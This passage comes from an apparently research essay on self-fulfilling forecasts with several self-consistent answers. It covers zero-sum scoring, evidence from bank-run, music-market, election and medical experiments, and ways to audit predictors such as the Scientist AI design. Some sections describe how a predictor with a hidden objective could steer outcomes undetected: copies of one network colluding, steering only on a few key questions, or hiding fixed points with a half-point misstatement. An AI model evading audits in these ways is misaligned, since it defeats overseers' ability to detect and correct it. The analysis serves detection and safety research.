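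Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, this scheme always leads the decision-maker to the action they most prefer. The proof assumes an equilibrium, in which no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

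The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the action with the best predicted results. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the forecasts' effect on this choice, so the networks were directly rewarded for steering it.

Networks with no countermeasure became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the results kept improving. Hudson then tried three ways of retraining networks that had already learned to steer. The most effective was zero-sum scoring between two slightly different versions of the same network, which reduced steering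 faster and further than removing the reward for it.

Like Krueger and colleagues' tests, these experiments show that small networks learn to influence outcomes when the training signal rewards it, and that changing the signal can prevent or undo this. In both cases the researchers had put the incentive there themselves, so they knew where it was. Neither set of experiments used a language model or tested whether a network picks one of several self-consistent forecasts because of a preference that its training didn't reward.

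For the founder, competing predictors could estimate her chance of success under each possible announcement. The scheme would reward honesty about the announcement that someone then chooses, with weaker incentives for honesty about the others. The scoring rule would supply reliable estimates of g, but the choice of announcement would still depend on the decision-maker's preferences. If the only aim is the company's success, the best announcement is 1, which is false because it gives the company a 95 per cent chance. If the announcement has to be self-consistent, the best one is 0.9.

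Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering, but a predictor with a hidden objective might steer anyway. If that objective were to get the fund to back the worse project, an honest rival would prevent this, because the fund would follow the rival's more favourable forecast for the better project. But two copies of the same network would share the objective. Both could report 0.2 for the better project, in which case the fund would back the worse one and their scores would tie at zero.

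## How often real questions have several self-consistent answers

If almost every question has a single fixed point, the dispute over how to choose among fixed points matters little in practice. A question can have several fixed points only if, over some range, raising the prediction raises the outcome by more than the prediction rose. Laboratory bank runs come closest to showing such a strong reaction, and some rules for rationing medical treatment would produce one. When people only see what others have chosen, they usually react too weakly to create several fixed points.

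### An effect is not enough

Most studies of self-fulfilling forecasts show only that a forecast changes behaviour. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017) had 40 people play a game in which inflating a balloon earns money until it bursts. Messages predicting better or worse odds changed how much risk the players took, although the odds never changed. The study doesn't show how steeply the reaction changes with the forecast. Slopes of 0.1 and 2 would both count as an effect, but only a slope of 2 could produce several fixed points.

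A forecast can also be closely tied to an outcome without coming true. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on the betting site Polymarket that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price rises over five minutes. Some traders who held the contract apparently moved Bitcoin's price just before the close. In periods with unusually heavy late trading against the favourite, a side whose odds implied at least a 90 per cent chance of winning lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. The manipulation made the published odds wrong, so it is not evidence of a second self-consistent forecast. The manipulation largely disappeared once Polymarket settled the contract on a 60-second average price, so the strength of the feedback depended on how the contract defined the event.

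### Bank runs

In a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, a sound bank can fail because depositors expect it to. Arifovic (2019) describes a laboratory version for groups of 70 to 90 people, each with a deposit of 1. In one variant, people who withdraw early get up to 1.54, and people who wait get 2 if everyone waits. The bank can't pay everyone 1.54, so if everyone withdraws early, they get 1 on average, and a lone depositor who waited would get nothing.

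Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that everyone will withdraw, and depositors believe it. Waiting then pays 2(1 − p) on average, while withdrawing pays 1.54(1 − p) + p, so waiting is better if p is below about 0.32. The actual probability of a run therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes 0.32, and announcements of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. This curve jumps up across the diagonal and has two fixed points, whereas the dam's curve has none because it jumps down across the diagonal.

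Real people don't follow the model exactly. In *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) varied the share of depositors who must wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. With the payoffs above, that share is about 70 per cent. Groups settled on waiting when the required share was low enough and on a run when it was high enough, with an intermediate zone between.

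Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, tested random public announcements that predicted how many people would withdraw in three versions of a game. In theory, a group could coordinate on the announcements in all three. Participants responded strongly only in the version where it was hardest to guess what the others would do. There, withdrawals tended to match the forecast whether it was high or low, so either forecast could come roughly true. The announcements had much less influence in the other two versions, which suggests that in practice each had only one fixed point.

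*Are Sunspots Learnable?*, by Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, reports an experiment in a different laboratory economy, which had three steady states. Some groups there also coordinated on announcements that had no bearing on the economy, while others appeared to settle at the low or the high steady state.

These experiments may understate the power of a real forecast, because a respected forecaster's number influences people more than a random one does. But the researchers chose payoffs that allow several equilibria, so the results show that people can reach different equilibria but don't measure how many real questions have such payoffs. The same caution applies to macroeconomic models. Okano (2026) explains in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* that these models often allow several self-consistent paths, so standard solution methods need a rule to select one.

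### Popular songs and popular answers

Unlike a bank deposit, which loses its value if everyone else withdraws, a song sounds the same however many people like it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, let 14,341 people download unknown songs and showed some of them what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

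In 2008, Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false information by reversing the download counts in two copies of the market partway through the experiment, so that the least popular of 48 songs appeared to be the most popular. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) recounts that the false ranking came true for some songs, but the best ones recovered in the long run. A later laboratory version of the market found no evidence of social influence.

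van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed this and other experiments by comparing an option's displayed popularity with the share of the next people who chose it. This is close to plotting g, with shares of choices in place of probabilities. False popularity can last only if the next share is at least as large as the displayed one. In the music market, the reversal promoted the weaker song in 20 pairs, and in every pair that song then lost ground. The other experiments show the same shortfall.

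| Task | Earlier choices for the promoted option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one correct answer among the others | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Donating to a project | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with a smaller lead | 80% | 66% |

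The slope is about 0.8 between the two urn results, about 1.15 between the two donation results, and about 2.2 between the two line-judging results, but every result lies below the diagonal. A slope above 1 isn't enough for several fixed points, because the curve also has to cross the diagonal again.

van de Rijt then ran a longer test, in which 5,068 people chose between two options on seven questions, such as which wallpaper they preferred. Without information about others, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the weaker option. When the display began by showing that 93 per cent had chosen it, about half of the first hundred people did so too. Its lead then shrank until the stronger option was ahead on all seven questions. Since the displayed share kept falling from 93 per cent to below 50, there was no high fixed point for it to settle at. From the first hundred choices and the no-information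 group, the average slope comes out at roughly 0.3.

The result changed when van de Rijt also made people's options depend on popularity. Each participant saw only the choices of two earlier participants, and if both had chosen the same option, the computer repeated that choice. The weaker option then kept its lead on two of the seven questions. An AI system that predicts what people will like and decides what they see could create the same conditions.

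### When a weak reaction moves a probability a lot

If the slope in people's choices is 0.3, the slope in the probability of an event can still be much larger. Suppose the event is that a majority chooses option A. When the forecaster announces a probability p for this event, the share choosing A has a mean of 0.35 + 0.3p and a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected share only from 50 to 53 per cent, but it raises the chance of a majority from 0.5 to about 0.73. The slope of g at 0.5 is about 2.4, and g has three fixed points, one near 0, one at 0.5 and one near 1.

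Whether there are several fixed points depends on how close the options are. If A would settle at 37 per cent support, as the weaker options did on average in van de Rijt's test, then with the same slope of 0.3 the only fixed point is near 0. So a forecast is most likely to have several correct values when the event depends on a threshold and the contest is nearly tied.

Close elections fit that description, but it matters which way voters react to the forecast. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play a game in which voting cost a dollar and the result won or lost them two dollars. A forecast 20 points above even odds lowered turnout by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points above lowered it by 6.9. Predicted vote shares had no detectable effect.

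How this affects the outcome depends on who stays at home. Suppose an evenly divided electorate has 60 per cent turnout, the winning margin has a standard deviation of five points, and the forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance that one candidate will win.

- If both sides' turnout falls equally, the candidate's chance stays at about 50 per cent, so the slope is near zero.
- If only the leader's supporters stay at home, the chance falls to about 28 per cent. The slope is about −1.1, and the question still has one fixed point.
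- If only the other side's supporters stay at home, the chance rises to about 72 per cent. The forecast roughly comes true, and there are fixed points near 0.15 and 0.85 as well as at 0.5.

Westwood and colleagues found no difference in the game between players on the leading and trailing sides, which fits the first case. In their survey experiment, win probabilities changed people's views more when their preferred candidate was ahead, which points towards the second. Neither result supports the third. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where voting after the release of exit polls lowered turnout by 12 points. That is a large effect in a real election, but we can't tell from total turnout which candidate gained.

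### Medical cut-offs

A rule that withholds treatment from patients with a poor prognosis can create two fixed points even for a single patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, which doctors might reserve for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Suppose a patient has a 5 per cent chance without the machine and a 30 per cent chance with it. Doctors will withhold the machine if the model predicts 5 per cent and use it if the model predicts 30 per cent, so either prediction would be correct.

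A patient's forecast can have more than one fixed point only if the cut-off for treatment lies between the patient's chances of survival with and without it. If a treatment adds only five percentage points, this happens only for patients whose untreated chance is within five points below the cut-off. Patients who would die either way have a single fixed point. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes between prophecies that change the outcome and "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors instead give a helpful treatment to the patients at highest risk, the forecast tends to be self-defeating.

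van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analysed such rules mathematically and in simulations. They call a model self-fulfilling if it ranks patients by risk at least as well after doctors start using it as before. That is a weaker condition than having several fixed points. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, because the model predicts early death for them. Those patients would have benefited most from it. They die sooner, and the model's ranking looks better than ever.

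They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both on past records and after deployment, deploying it has changed nothing. Calibration on past records makes the forecast equal to the baseline, and calibration after deployment makes it equal to g(p), so the baseline and g(p) must be equal. Passing both checks is little reassurance, as the ECMO patient shows. If the hospital's past patients all received ECMO, a model trained on their records predicts 30 per cent, and doctors continue to use the machine. If none of them did, it predicts 5 per cent, and doctors continue to withhold it. Both models pass both checks, and past practice determines which fixed point the hospital stays at.

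Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so the number of patients in this position is unknown. But they cite a real practice of this kind, in which doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer.

### Reactions close to one for one

A question with only one fixed point can cause similar trouble if the slope of g is near 1. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study conformal prediction, which reports a set of outcomes meant to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. They measure feedback by L, which limits how far the distribution of outcomes can shift for a given change in the predictor. For a single yes-or-no event, L limits the slope of g. They prove that when L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee the chosen probability at the fixed point in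 every possible environment and still report informative sets.

The proof compares two environments. In one, the event's probability is higher than the announced probability, for example by 0.01, up to a ceiling of 0.99. In the other, it is lower by 0.01, down to a floor of 0.01. For the same announcement, the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.02, yet the only fixed point is 0.99 in the first environment and 0.01 in the second. Someone with limited data would find nearly every answer plausible, just as a forecaster for the startup can't tell 0.85 from a true fixed point.

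When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². That is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9.

Mahrous and Di Pietro work out L for a bank that lends to applicants above a credit-score cut-off. Here L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by how densely applicants cluster around the cut-off. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. For L to reach 1, applicants would have to be five times as concentrated near the cut-off. This suggests that L is well below 1 for many lending decisions.

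### When many people use the same predictor

The overall reaction to a forecast can become steeper because more people read it, even if no individual reader reacts more strongly than before. In the evenly matched contest, suppose only some people read the forecast and the rest split evenly. If 40 per cent read it, the slope of g at 0.5 is 0.96, and 0.5 is the only fixed point. If half read it, there are also fixed points at about 0.14 and 0.86, so the predictor can choose between correct answers. If 80 per cent read it, these two points move to about 0.01 and 0.99.

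In a bank run, each reader may also react more strongly to a forecast when more people have read it. A depositor has little reason to fear a run if no one else has read the forecast, but good reason to withdraw if they know that everyone else has.

The startup example gives the opposite result, because its curve barely rises above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9. If people who never see the forecast account for 2 per cent of the outcome, the chance of success is 0.98 × g(p) + 0.02 × 0.4, and only the low fixed point remains. The founder's question therefore has three correct answers only if nearly everyone who affects her company's success reads the same forecast.

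Dividing the readers among rival predictors doesn't necessarily leave only one self-consistent answer. If five predictors each have a fifth of the readers in the evenly matched contest, each one's forecast has a slope of at most 0.48, so each has a single correct answer once the other four have published. But all five can correctly announce a number near 0, or all five can correctly announce a number near 1.

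Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general condition for such cases. They build a matrix of how strongly each predictor's output affects each predictor's best answer, then calculate its spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which a small change grows with each round of feedback. If the radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of answers. For the five predictors it is 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, the same as for one predictor with all the readers. Many weak influences can therefore add up to a strong one, but only if they form a loop. If one predictor affects another and nothing feeds back, the radius is zero.

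In 2018, an error in one election forecast quickly changed other people's expectations, though it didn't change who won. On the night of the US congressional elections, the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight mistakenly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives to 60 per cent. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50 per cent, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Little else was happening that could explain the jump.

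*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that AI predictions influence outcomes more as they become more widely used. It suggests learning from patients whose doctors had no AI forecast or treated them despite a poor one. If every hospital used the same model and the same cut-off, there would be few such patients, and the evidence that an ECMO patient could have had a 30 per cent chance would disappear. This is a plausible reason to worry about shared predictors, but neither this argument nor the FiveThirtyEight error is a measurement of how the slope of g changes as more people rely on one system.

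### Measuring the reaction

Randomised announcements could show whether a given type of question has several fixed points. Across many similar, unrelated cases, researchers would announce 0.1 for some, 0.3 for others and so on up to 0.9, and record how often the event happened at each number. They would leave some cases without a forecast to measure the baseline. Everyone involved in a case would have to see the same number, as in the bank-run experiments. Westwood and colleagues drew a separate forecast for each player, which measures how one voter responds but not what happens when a whole electorate reads the same forecast.

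The number of cases an experiment would need depends on how far the curve is from the diagonal. For startups like the founder's, announcing 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.42, and about 150 cases would be enough to detect that gap at two standard errors. At 0.85, the gap is less than half a percentage point, so detecting it would take roughly 24,000 cases. Such experiments could easily find widely separated fixed points like those of a bank run, but not ones that depend on a small bump in the curve.

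Readers must also believe the forecasts. If they learn that researchers drew the numbers at random, they will probably react less than they would to a real forecast, but deceiving investors or patients about their prospects would be hard to justify. A milder experiment would randomly shift honest forecasts up or down by a few points. That would measure how strongly the outcome responds to small changes around the current forecast, but a weak response there doesn't rule out another fixed point far away.

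Even a precise measurement for startups or banks wouldn't show how often the questions people actually ask AI systems have several self-consistent answers. Researchers would have to sample those questions to find out. The existing experiments can't provide an estimate because their designers chose settings where they expected people to influence one another.

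## Whether a biased choice could be detected

The risk depends partly on whether anyone would notice a predictor that kept choosing among correct answers to serve a hidden objective. Coherence and calibration tests would not reveal it. An auditor can also repeat the choice, look for a bias across many choices, or check whether the predictor treats mirror-image outcomes alike. The first two methods depend on an honest account of what would have happened if the predictor had announced other answers, and nobody can check that account against events.

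### Repeating the choice

If the selection rule is public and deterministic, an auditor who knows g can check a single choice by applying the rule again, even for a question that comes up only once. Heitzig calls the set rule "about as auditable as a rule can be", because it is deterministic and its only setting is the kind of set it may report.

Someone has to record the rule for choosing a fixed point before the question arrives. Otherwise an operator who wanted 0.9 could claim afterwards that the rule was to make success as likely as possible, and one who wanted 0.1 could claim that it was to update from the baseline. In either case, recalculating the prediction with the claimed rule would give the number the operator wanted.

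An auditor can't repeat a coin toss, but the operators can replace it with a public number that doesn't exist yet. For example, they could state in advance that the system will announce 0.9 if next week's lottery draw ends in an even digit, and 0.1 otherwise.

The auditor rarely knows g and usually has only the predictor's estimates of it. Repeating the search then shows that the code followed its rule given those estimates, but not that the estimates are right.

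### Counting choices

An auditor can't repeat the choice if a trained network makes it by some unknown process, but can look for a pattern across many questions. Suppose a forecaster should choose between 0.1 and 0.9 as evenly as a fair coin would, but actually announces 0.9 for 60 per cent of startups. The number of independent questions needed to detect this is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

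The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to about 5 per cent if the forecaster chooses by a fair coin, and the 0.84 gives the auditor about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean. With 194 startups, the auditor raises the alarm if 0.9 appears at least 111 times or at most 83 times.

The auditor can run this test before any startup succeeds or fails. Detecting the lean by counting successes would take about 305 startups, because the lean raises the success rate only from 50 to 58 per cent.

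| Share of startups given 0.9 | Startups needed to detect the lean | Extra successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 8 |
| 60% | 194 | 16 |
| 55% | 783 | 31 |
| 51% | 19,620 | 157 |

A smaller lean has a larger total effect before the auditor is likely to detect it. Halving the lean halves its effect on each startup but roughly quadruples the number of startups the auditor needs to detect it.

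These figures are for detecting a lean towards either success or failure. An auditor who knew which direction to look for would need 153 startups instead of 194. But a hidden objective might have nothing to do with success in general. Suppose a forecaster favours one supplier's customers, announcing 0.9 for 60 per cent of them and for 40 per cent of other startups. If the two groups are the same size, half of all startups get 0.9, so the overall count looks fair.

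The auditor can test for many such patterns with a modest increase in the number of startups. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the auditor needs about 464 startups for 100 possible patterns and about 985 for a million. Thinking of the right pattern is harder, and the test can only find a pattern that is on the list.

Links between questions reduce the number of independent choices. Suppose 200 startups fall into twenty groups of ten, and the startups in each group are so interdependent that they must all get the same answer. The forecaster then makes only twenty choices. An auditor who counted them as 200 would wrongly find bias in an unbiased forecaster about half the time. Detecting a 60–40 lean would take 194 groups, or 1,940 startups. Similarly, a deterministic forecaster that gives the same answer to 1,000 nearly identical startups may have made only one choice.

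Bias is even harder to detect on rare questions with high stakes. Even if a forecaster always steers the same way, the auditor needs six independent questions to reach the 5 per cent level, because five fair coin tosses all match about 6 per cent of the time. Some questions, such as whether a particular currency will collapse, don't come up six times.

A forecaster could also steer on a few important questions and toss a coin on the rest. If it steers on ten questions out of 1,000, the expected number of choices in its preferred direction rises from 500 to 505, while chance alone typically moves that number by about 16. An auditor who had listed the ten important questions in advance would see ten identical choices, which a fair coin produces about once in 500 attempts. So the auditor has to decide which questions matter before seeing the answers.

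Comparing the forecasts to a fair coin also makes sense only if the rule is supposed to pick optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally often. Updating from the baseline gives 0.1 for every startup like the founder's, so 194 pessimistic forecasts out of 194 would not be evidence of a hidden objective.

### Swapping the outcomes

Another approach is to ask whether a predictor would treat two outcomes the same way if they were swapped. Fornasiere and colleagues view preferring one outcome to another as breaking an existing symmetry. On their account, an ordinary classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially give one class double weight.

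Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a formal condition, consequence-invariance. It has three parts:

1. A shuffle, σ, rearranges the possible histories of the world. It may change the future but not the past, and every set of histories must keep the same prior probability.
2. Each statement y has a shuffled version, σy, which is true in exactly the histories that σ produces from those where y is true.
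3. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and every question whose shuffled version the predictor can also answer.

The Bayesian posterior meets this condition automatically. It is a ratio of the prior probabilities of two events that both include the observed data, and a shuffle changes neither the data nor those probabilities.

Their main example is a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place right or left at each step. Before each step, the system publishes its probability q that the marker will move right, given its position. If q is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of a move to the right is exactly q. If q is lower, the chance is 1/4, and if q is higher, the chance is 3/4. Every answer from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore a fixed point. (The inequality printed in the paper gives a chance of 1 − q instead, which would leave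 1/2 as the only fixed point, but the surrounding text needs the chance to be q.)

If the system always answers 1/2, the marker's average position after 100 steps is 0. If it always answers 3/4, the marker moves 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 places to the right per step on average, so it ends up around 50, give or take about 9. In both cases, every forecast is self-consistent and the forecasts are calibrated.

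Reflecting the whole situation about 0 turns moves to the right into moves to the left, position 5 into −5, and a published q into 1 − q. If all published answers are equally likely under the prior, this reflection is an allowed shuffle. Consequence-invariance then requires the system's probability of a move to the right at position z to equal its probability of a move to the left at −z. The answers at z and −z must therefore add up to 1, and the answer at 0 must be 1/2.

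| What the system does | Answer at −5 | Answer at 0 | Answer at 5 | Allowed by the reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes right | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| Steers towards 10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Steers away from 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |

Steering towards 10 fails because the system has to push the marker right from both −5 and 5, but steering towards 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image. Steering towards 0 is also effective, keeping the marker about one place from 0 on average. A constant answer of 1/2 would leave it about eight places away after 100 steps.

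The last row is more worrying because it shows that the reflection test can miss a preference for predictable worlds. A system that pushes the marker outwards passes because it favours neither right nor left, but it makes each step away from 0 easier to predict, with an expected squared error of 0.19 instead of 0.25.

Other shuffles can close some of these gaps. In a variant of the example, the positions lie on a circle and the starting point is chosen at random after the system is released. Rotating the circle is then an allowed shuffle, so the system must give the same answer at every position and can't steer towards any of them.

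An auditor who knows the symmetry needs far less data for this check than for counting choices. The auditor can detect a system that always answers 3/4 by asking one question about position 0.

Real questions are rarely this symmetric. For the startup, we could try swapping an announcement of 0.9 with one of 0.1, and success with failure. If both announcements are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities match, because success after 0.9 is as likely as failure after 0.1. But the funding probabilities don't match, because investors fund the next round with probability 0.95 after an announcement of 0.9 and decline to with probability 0.90 after an announcement of 0.1. A more complicated swap could make all the probabilities match, but it would turn "investors fund the next round" into a statement that nobody would think to ask about.

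Bengio and colleagues present consequence-invariance as a specification, not a practical test of a finished system. To prove a violation from outside, an auditor would have to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events and keeps everything else about the world consistent. Bengio and colleagues also note that the protection depends on how many shuffles lead to questions the predictor can express, but they do not analyse that number.

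A clear result would still not show whether the predictor has a goal. An untrained network will almost certainly fail the test because its errors are lopsided, and a predictor that answers 1/2 to everything will pass. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require the training process, rather than every network it produces, to be invariant.

### Answers that nobody announces

Outcomes test the reaction function only at the announcements someone actually makes. Decision markets, in which experts forecast the results of several possible actions before someone picks one, have the same problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision-maker can check only the forecasts for the chosen action, because the other actions are not taken.

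More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved that if the forecast follows deterministically from a case's features, developers can't identify the forecast's effect from records of features, forecasts and outcomes alone. If every startup like the founder's got a forecast of 0.1 and a tenth of them succeeded, a developer couldn't tell from the records whether the forecast discouraged investors or such startups have a 10 per cent chance whatever anyone announces.

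A predictor with a hidden objective could exploit this. Suppose the Scaffold's rule would select 0.9 for the founder. The true curve rises at most 0.46 percentage points above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9, so the Predictor can hide both upper fixed points by understating g by half a percentage point from 0.75 upwards. The Scaffold then publishes 0.1, and about 10 per cent of such startups succeed, as forecast.

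An auditor who repeats the search with the same Predictor also gets 0.1. An auditor who counts the Predictor's choices between fixed points leaves this question out, because it appears to have only one. Coherence tests don't reveal the misstatement if the Predictor adjusts its related answers to match. Detecting it from outcomes at two standard errors would require announcing 0.85 to about 20,000 such startups.

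Other reaction functions would require a much larger misstatement. In the laboratory bank-run game, a run becomes certain once the announced probability passes about 0.32. To hide the fixed point at 1, a predictor would have to claim that the probability of a run after announcing 0.33 is below 0.33, when it is really 1. A few laboratory trials would expose the false claim, but nobody would try this on a real bank.

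The auditor could also compare the Predictor's curve with one from an independently trained system. This would probably expose an error as large as the one in the bank-run example, unless both systems shared it. But two honest networks could easily differ by half a point, so the comparison would help little in the startup case.

### How likely such an error is

One reply to this worry comes from the Scientist AI design, which trains the Predictor to match the posterior. A Predictor that misstates what would happen given do(answer = 0.9) departs from that target, and training does not reward it for the effects of the misstatement. The design also requires training to cover the questions that affect the Predictor's estimates of harm, including questions of this kind.

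The reply also relies on the design's assumption that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. If so, a false theory of how investors will behave should also explain their past behaviour badly. This helps only to the extent that past investors responded to similar forecasts. If nobody ever gave them a forecast of 0.9, many theories of how investors respond to one will fit the data.

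Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also have to argue that dangerous errors are rare among imperfect Predictors. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the Guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. Their main safety theorem says that, at any point in training,

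P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

They sort randomly initialised networks into narrow bands by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. Training can multiply the share within a band by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the dangerous share in that band. Each share is at most C × R, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so this sum is at most C × R.

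The only difficult step is showing that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They give the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, which requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each error had a one in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

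However, independence matters a great deal for fixed points. Suppose the Predictor's error is the same throughout the range from 0.8 to 0.9, is equally likely to be high or low, and has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chance that it hides the upper fixed points is then about 32 per cent. If 100 startups had independent errors, the chance of this happening for all of them would be about 10⁻⁴⁹. But if the Predictor is slightly too pessimistic about confident forecasts in general, one error affects all 100 startups, and the chance that it hides the upper fixed points for all of them is still about 32 per cent.

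Training would barely penalise that error. At an announcement of 0.85, no forecaster could avoid an expected squared error of about 0.12, and understating the probability by half a percentage point adds only 0.000025. So a slightly pessimistic Predictor and an honest one could easily be in the same loss band. The argument for a small R is therefore weak in this case, although this doesn't refute the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that R may not be small if harmful errors lie in directions that are common among networks with the same loss.

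The safety case also rests on several assumptions that nobody has proved:

- **Rarity.** Dangerous Predictors must be rare in every loss band at initialisation. Bengio and colleagues give a geometric argument for this but have not established it for any specific harm. The argument concerns networks that start from random settings, not ones built on an existing language model.
- **Limited concentration.** Training must not make dangerous Predictors much more common within a band. The theorem takes this as a premise. Removing the reward for consequences makes the premise more plausible, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident.
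- **A safe target.** Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have to be safe behind the Guardrail. Many forecasts that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm.
- **Neutral inputs.** Nobody may have chosen the prior or the data so that honest answers lead to harmful outcomes.
- **A single Predictor.** The theorem does not cover several Predictors that affect one another.

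Bengio and colleagues concede that C and R cannot be calculated in practice. The theorem therefore shows what a safety case would need to establish, but gives no numerical assurance about a particular system.

### Announcing answers at random

Randomising announcements could check the Predictor's estimates of g as well as measure how readers react. The Predictor would first estimate g for every possible announcement. In a small share of cases, a random draw outside the Predictor would then decide what to publish. Since the Predictor gives its estimates before the draw, it can't be honest only about the announcements that will be tested.

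Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that randomisation solves the identification problem for any forecast that has a positive chance of being published in each kind of case. They also ran simulations using US census data and an invented reaction to predictions. When past predictions were deterministic, giving them to the model as an input made it worse at anticipating a new predictor's effects. Randomising the past predictions avoided this problem.

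Decision markets also need randomness, to give experts a reason to be honest about every option. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues identify when experts have this incentive. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that giving every action some chance of being chosen can make honesty an expert's best strategy. Hudson finds that random choice also gives competing predictors a stronger incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes.

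The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an action that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) notes that the probability of this can be as small as the decision-maker likes, but very small probabilities make the experts' rewards erratic and expose the decision-maker to large losses. Scientist AI's training rules forbid rewarding the Predictor in this way, so the outcomes could only inform a later training run.

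Suppose the operators randomise 1 per cent of forecasts, spread evenly over ten numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. Each number is then randomly assigned to one startup in 1,000. Detecting a ten-point misstatement at 0.85 takes about 50 startups assigned that forecast, so about 50,000 startups in total. Detecting the half-point misstatement that hides the upper fixed points would take about 20 million.

The test would also harm some founders. A founder who happened to receive a forecast of 0.15 would have about a 13 per cent chance of success, whereas the best self-consistent forecast would have given her a 90 per cent chance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raise a similar objection about loans, where random predictions would mean random interest rates, and note that regulation currently prevents lenders from setting rates this way.

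They also identify two ways to learn the effect without randomising. One requires the deployed model to be more complicated than the direct relationship between a case's features and its outcome. The other uses predictions that fall into separate categories, so that researchers can compare similar cases on either side of a cut-off. Both assume that the effects of the features and the prediction on the outcome add together. The basic version of the first method also assumes that the prediction's effect is a straight line, which rules out multiple separate fixed points because a straight line can't cross the diagonal more than once.

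Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring experts against a proxy, which is a signal that is related to the outcome and that the decision-maker can observe whichever action they choose. In their example, a company choosing between two products has some private evidence about one of them. The experts forecast that evidence instead of the product's eventual success, so their rewards don't depend on the company's choice.

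In the startup example, researchers could ask investors what they would do after reading a forecast of 0.9, and compare their replies with the Predictor's estimates. This wouldn't harm the founder if the survey stayed private. But people don't always do what they say they would, and a survey is unlikely to be accurate to half a percentage point. It could more plausibly reveal a second fixed point when reactions are strong, as in a bank run.

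### Tests in artificial settings

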